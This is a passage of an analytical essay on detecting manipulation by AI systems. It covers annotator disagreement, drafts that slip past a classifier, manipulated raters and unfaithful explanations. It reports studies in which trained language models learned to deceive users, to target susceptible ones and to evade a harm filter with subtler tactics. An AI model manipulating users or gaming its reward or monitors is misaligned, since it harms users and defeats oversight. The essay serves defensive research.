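|---|---|---|
| Film dialogues | Is it manipulative? | 0.60 |
| Reality show | Is it manipulative? | 0.43 |
| Courtrooms | Is it manipulative? | 0.68 |
| Courtrooms | Who is the main manipulator? | 0.59 |
| Texts about young people | How clearly is influence present? | 0.41 |
| Texts about young people | How serious would the consequences be? | 0.14 |
| Texts about young people | Did the person give in? | 0.91 |
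| AI agents | Did an agent try to persuade, refuse, and so on? | 0.27 |

In one of the texts about young people, a mother tells her son Kuba not to wear ripped jeans to school and holds up a well-dressed classmate as an example. A teenage annotator thought she was belittling him to make him stop expressing himself, and rated the likely consequences as significant. A communication expert thought she wanted him to take better care of his appearance, and rated the consequences as moderate. The expert also pointed out that Kuba used an influence technique too when he said that everyone wears such jeans.

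Annotators of these texts agreed about whether the person gave in but not about how much harm would follow, as we would expect if they saw the same facts and evaluated them differently. But the contrast arises partly because annotators could answer "hard to assess". They did so more than 2,000 times when asked whether the person gave in, so agreement on that question was measured on the easier cases. People also disagree about apparently factual questions. For example, the crowd workers confirmed only 43% of the refusals recorded in the original scoring of the AI agents.

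Kappa can mislead too. On another part of the task in *Inter-Agent Influence*, pairs of crowd workers agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, which happens when most answers are the same. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.11 for sycophancy in chatbots, which was low partly because the three annotators saw sycophancy nearly everywhere.

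People agree much more under some conditions. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts who labelled deception in AI systems' replies reached an agreement score of 0.84. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a score of 0.78 between its two lead authors, who looked for manipulative tricks in chatbot replies, although a third of the replies followed a script that called for such tricks. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), agreement among annotators of propaganda rose from about 0.6 to about 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements. Some disagreement is therefore just misunderstanding, which training can reduce. But annotators can also reach agreement by adopting a rule narrower than the concept.

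Majority voting can hide disagreement that more careful annotation would not remove. Suppose one annotator calls influence manipulative when it is covert, another when it exploits a weakness, and a third when it harms the target. Each applies their own criterion consistently. The majority label then treats influence as manipulative when it has at least two of these features, a rule that none of them accepts. The majority would never label an open, harmless guilt trip manipulative, although the second annotator always would because it exploits a weakness.

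Close votes are also unstable. If 60% of people would call a remark manipulative, most members of a random panel of five would call it manipulative about 68% of the time. Two such panels would therefore disagree with each other about 43% of the time.

Gao and colleagues accepted annotators for their web videos only if they scored at least 85% on a test drawn from the film dialogues on which all three of the earlier students had agreed. This excludes careless people, but also anyone who consistently uses the word "manipulation" differently, so the labels don't reflect their judgments.

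A better method is to keep every annotator's answers, as Szczęsny and colleagues do in their released data, and train the classifier to predict how many people in each group would object. A company might then learn that most teenagers but few parents would find a reply manipulative. It would still have to decide whose objections count and how many are enough, but it would make that decision knowingly.

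### Selecting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's measured error rate applies to replies like those in the test. If a company uses the classifier to choose among replies, or to train the system that writes them, the replies that reach customers may be quite different.

Suppose a sales assistant writes several drafts of each reply. A classifier rejects the drafts it labels manipulative, and the company sends whichever remaining draft it expects to sell the most. One draft in 1,000 is manipulative, gets past the classifier and would also outsell every ordinary draft. If the assistant writes only one draft, there is a 0.1% chance that the company sends a reply of this kind. If it writes 1,000, the company sends one unless all 1,000 drafts are ordinary, so the probability is

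$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A classifier that let through only a tenth as many of these drafts would reduce the danger, but writing ten times as many drafts would bring it back:

| Drafts per reply | One bad draft in 1,000 | One bad draft in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Training a system by trial and error has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever scores well over a great many attempts.

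In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training by rewarding language models for winning the approval of simulated users in several settings, including personal advice and travel bookings. The models had already had safety training, and most behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, they learned to deceive or manipulate users when that won approval. In one setting, where only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

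The researchers then had another model discard the training conversations it judged harmful. They tried several versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but sometimes the manipulation became subtler. In the booking setting, the model trained on the filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all.

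Sometimes the judge missed the manipulation. In other settings it removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect this behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the models' results on those tests, but they behaved only slightly better with users.

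These experiments used simulated users, and both the trained models and the judge were weak by 2026 standards. A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes, but a stronger trained model would also be better at finding those that remained. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A single fixed classifier is easier to exploit in this respect because it has the same weaknesses every time.

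One remedy is to use a second classifier only to check the winning draft. Suppose it catches nine in ten of the manipulative drafts that the first classifier misses. With 10,000 drafts per reply, about 10% of the replies sent would still be manipulative. If the company instead picked the best draft that passed both classifiers, the figure would be 63%. The company must therefore not replace a rejected draft with the next-best one, because that would make the second classifier part of the selection. The second classifier would catch fewer of the first's mistakes if both had learned from the same labels.

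### Judges who have been won over

Othello still calls Iago honest after killing Desdemona. If someone had asked him earlier whether Iago was manipulating him, he would presumably have said no, and the manipulation itself would have made his answer worthless.

Companies that collect approval ratings from users rely on people who, like Othello, may not notice that they are being manipulated. Suppose 100 customers receive manipulative messages. The manipulation works on 60 of them, of whom 10 notice it, and fails on 40, of whom 30 notice it. If everyone who notices reports it, 30 of the 40 reports will be of failed attempts. A classifier trained on these reports would learn mostly from clumsy manipulation and would be trained to accept 50 of the 60 messages that worked.

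Outside observers can do better because the influence wasn't aimed at them. In some of the conversations Williams and colleagues simulated, any observer could see that the user was approving of a harmful reply. But observers often know fewer of the facts. Someone who reads only the sister's message doesn't know why her brother missed the play, though he does. However, an observer with access to the system could find out that her assistant gets a reward if he lends the money, which he may not know.

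Observers' labels are also a poor guide to which influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some conversations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the hidden goal of changing people's minds about a public policy. Another model found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet there was no significant difference between the two conditions in how often people changed their minds.

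Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change in belief, and disparaging other people with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have used guilt and fear when people were already resisting. But if obvious techniques put people off, labels based on them will miss some of the influence that matters most.

Researchers can look for effective influence by asking a model to predict the change in belief instead of labelling the text. When Shen and colleagues did this, the predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes, but were off by an average of about 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. Somebody would still have to judge whether the system had caused the change by fair means.

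Researchers could fairly easily compare users' judgements of manipulation with those of observers. Shen and colleagues told participants about the assistant's hidden aim at the end of the session. Researchers could ask participants whether the assistant had manipulated them, reveal the aim and then ask again, while observers labelled the same conversations. If the participants whose beliefs had moved furthest were also the most likely to change their answer, that would suggest that users' ratings are least reliable when manipulation succeeds. Learning about a hidden aim might make anyone suspicious, even of harmless advice, so researchers could use participants whose assistants had benevolent hidden aims, as some did in the study, as a comparison group.

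### When people's judgments change

Even the same person may not label a text the same way twice. Szczęsny and colleagues had each annotator label 30 texts at the start of the project and again after labelling about 175 others. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) found that annotators kept 65% of their original choices of influence technique on average. They kept about three quarters of their labels for flattery but only 41% of those for "liking".

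The paper interprets this as growing skill, because annotators often replaced a vague category with a more specific one. That may be right, but a classifier trained on the first set of labels would still learn something different from one trained on the second.

A whole society's judgments might change too, partly because of the systems the classifier is supposed to judge. One of Cohen's criteria for manipulation is how unexpected the influence is in the situation, and expectations can shift. If most chatbots started telling users who wanted to log off that they would be missed, people might come to expect this and stop calling it manipulative.

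Their new verdict could be correct. The word might have changed its meaning, or the remark might have become a courtesy, like "yours sincerely", that influences nobody. But people might also have become so used to the pressure that they no longer notice it, and the labels would look the same in each case.

A fixed classifier would keep applying the old standard even if the remark had become harmless. Retraining could instead make the classifier stop flagging replies that are still manipulative. Suppose each year people stop objecting to a tenth of the replies they objected to the year before, because AI systems have accustomed them to such replies. A company that retrained its classifier every year would find that it always agreed with the latest annotators, but after seven years the classifier would flag fewer than half of the replies it had flagged at the start.

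The company could detect this by having new annotators rejudge old cases. It could also compare people who use AI systems constantly with people who rarely do. If only the heavy users had become more lenient, that would be some evidence that the systems had changed users' judgment, although heavy users might have been more tolerant to begin with.

The company would have to ask people for their reasons to find out whether the change was for the worse. For example, "Everyone knows the chatbot doesn't mean it" is a better reason for calling the remark harmless than "they all do it".

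### Verdicts without reasons

Suppose a platform blocks the sister's message because a classifier gave it a score of 0.73. If the platform had a rule against making people feel guilty about things they couldn't help, she could reply that her brother wasn't in hospital and had simply forgotten. With only a score, she has no specific claim to dispute. An auditor can count the classifier's errors on a sample of messages, but can't tell from that count whether it blocked hers for a good reason.

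Some methods estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's verdict. When Khanna and colleagues applied one of them to a conversation from *Survivor*, the words that counted towards "manipulative" included "anxious", "situation" and "teamwork". Such a list may help an engineer find a fault, but it doesn't give a person judged manipulative a reason she could contest in an appeal.

Language models can explain their verdicts in ordinary sentences, which are easier to challenge, but they can also write plausible explanations for wrong verdicts. Gao and colleagues had a large model write such explanations so that smaller models could learn by criticising them, and found that the faulty explanations were often elaborate. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct, or that the stated reasons led to it.

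The large model's explanations were less informative when the correct verdict on a dialogue was "not manipulative". They tended to list tactics that the dialogue didn't contain. Someone who complained that a chatbot had manipulated her would learn little from such a list.

Training can also distort the reasons a model gives. When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. That model was giving advice, not judging manipulation, but a judge trained to reach convenient verdicts might learn to justify them in the same way.

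Researchers have paid less attention to reasons than to verdicts. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their moral verdicts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable rather than whether it matched a particular answer.

Explanations can still help if the platform tests them. If the explanation is that the brother couldn't help missing the play, the platform can change that fact in the description and rerun the classifier. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. The sister could appeal in the same way, by supplying a fact the classifier didn't have.

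A defender of classifiers could point out that human judges also apply words like "unreasonable" without a definition, and that the reasons they give may not be why they decided as they did. Courts still work tolerably well, because judges have to give reasons that fit earlier cases and a higher court can reject those reasons. A platform could likewise accept a classifier's verdict only if the stated reason passed testing and fitted similar cases, with a person deciding appeals. How the model had reached its verdict would then matter less.

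### Using a causal safeguard as well

Causal safeguards such as path-specific objectives don't depend on anyone's labels, and an outsider can inspect and dispute the causal graph. But they can't distinguish deserved guilt from undeserved guilt, and they let through manipulation that the system has no incentive to produce. A classifier can try to handle both problems, but it is vulnerable to a system that stands to gain from the classifier's mistakes.

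A designer might therefore use both a causal screen for incentives and human or model judgment for the hard cases. The sales assistant shows why this could work. The 63% figure assumed that manipulative drafts sell best. If the company scored each draft as though the customer's guilt and fear would stay the same, drafts that worked by changing those feelings would lose their advantage. If manipulative drafts then scored no better than the others, the chance of sending one that the classifier had missed would fall to 0.1%, even with the same classifier. The chance would stay higher if such drafts also scored well for another reason, as the sister's complaint did when it came with a promise to repay.

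The benefit of using both a causal screen and a judge depends on how the designer combines them. Suppose the screen flags 95% of manipulative messages, and the judge recognises 80% of the manipulative messages she sees. If she sees only the flagged messages and decides which to block, together they stop 76%, fewer than the 80% she would stop alone, because she never sees the messages the screen misses. If either can block a message and their mistakes are independent, they stop 99%, but they also block every fair complaint that the screen flags.

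It may be better to use the causal method in training, to remove the incentive to manipulate, and have the judge review the messages themselves. The sister's assistant would gain nothing by making her brother feel guilty, but she could still ask it to send her complaint, and the judge would consider why he had missed the play. People couldn't read every message, so a model could handle the clear cases and send people the ones where annotators would probably disagree, along with a random sample of the rest to show how much it was missing.

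The judge's verdicts would have to stay out of the assistant's reward. Otherwise the assistant would again have a reason to look for her mistakes or to influence her.

The company could also bring the old incentive back by accident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes removing an incentive, for example by restricting what a system can do, from hiding it by training the system with an inaccurate causal model. A path-specific objective only hides the incentive, because in the real world people who feel guilty still lend more money. If the company tried ten versions of the assistant and kept the one that got the most loans, it might choose the version that happened to make people feel the most guilt.

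Someone also has to choose which states of mind the causal method protects and whose judgments the classifier learns from. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* recommends auditing and more democratic control of AI systems alongside technical work. That makes sense here, because a company that profits from the loans has a reason to leave guilt unprotected and to choose lenient annotators.
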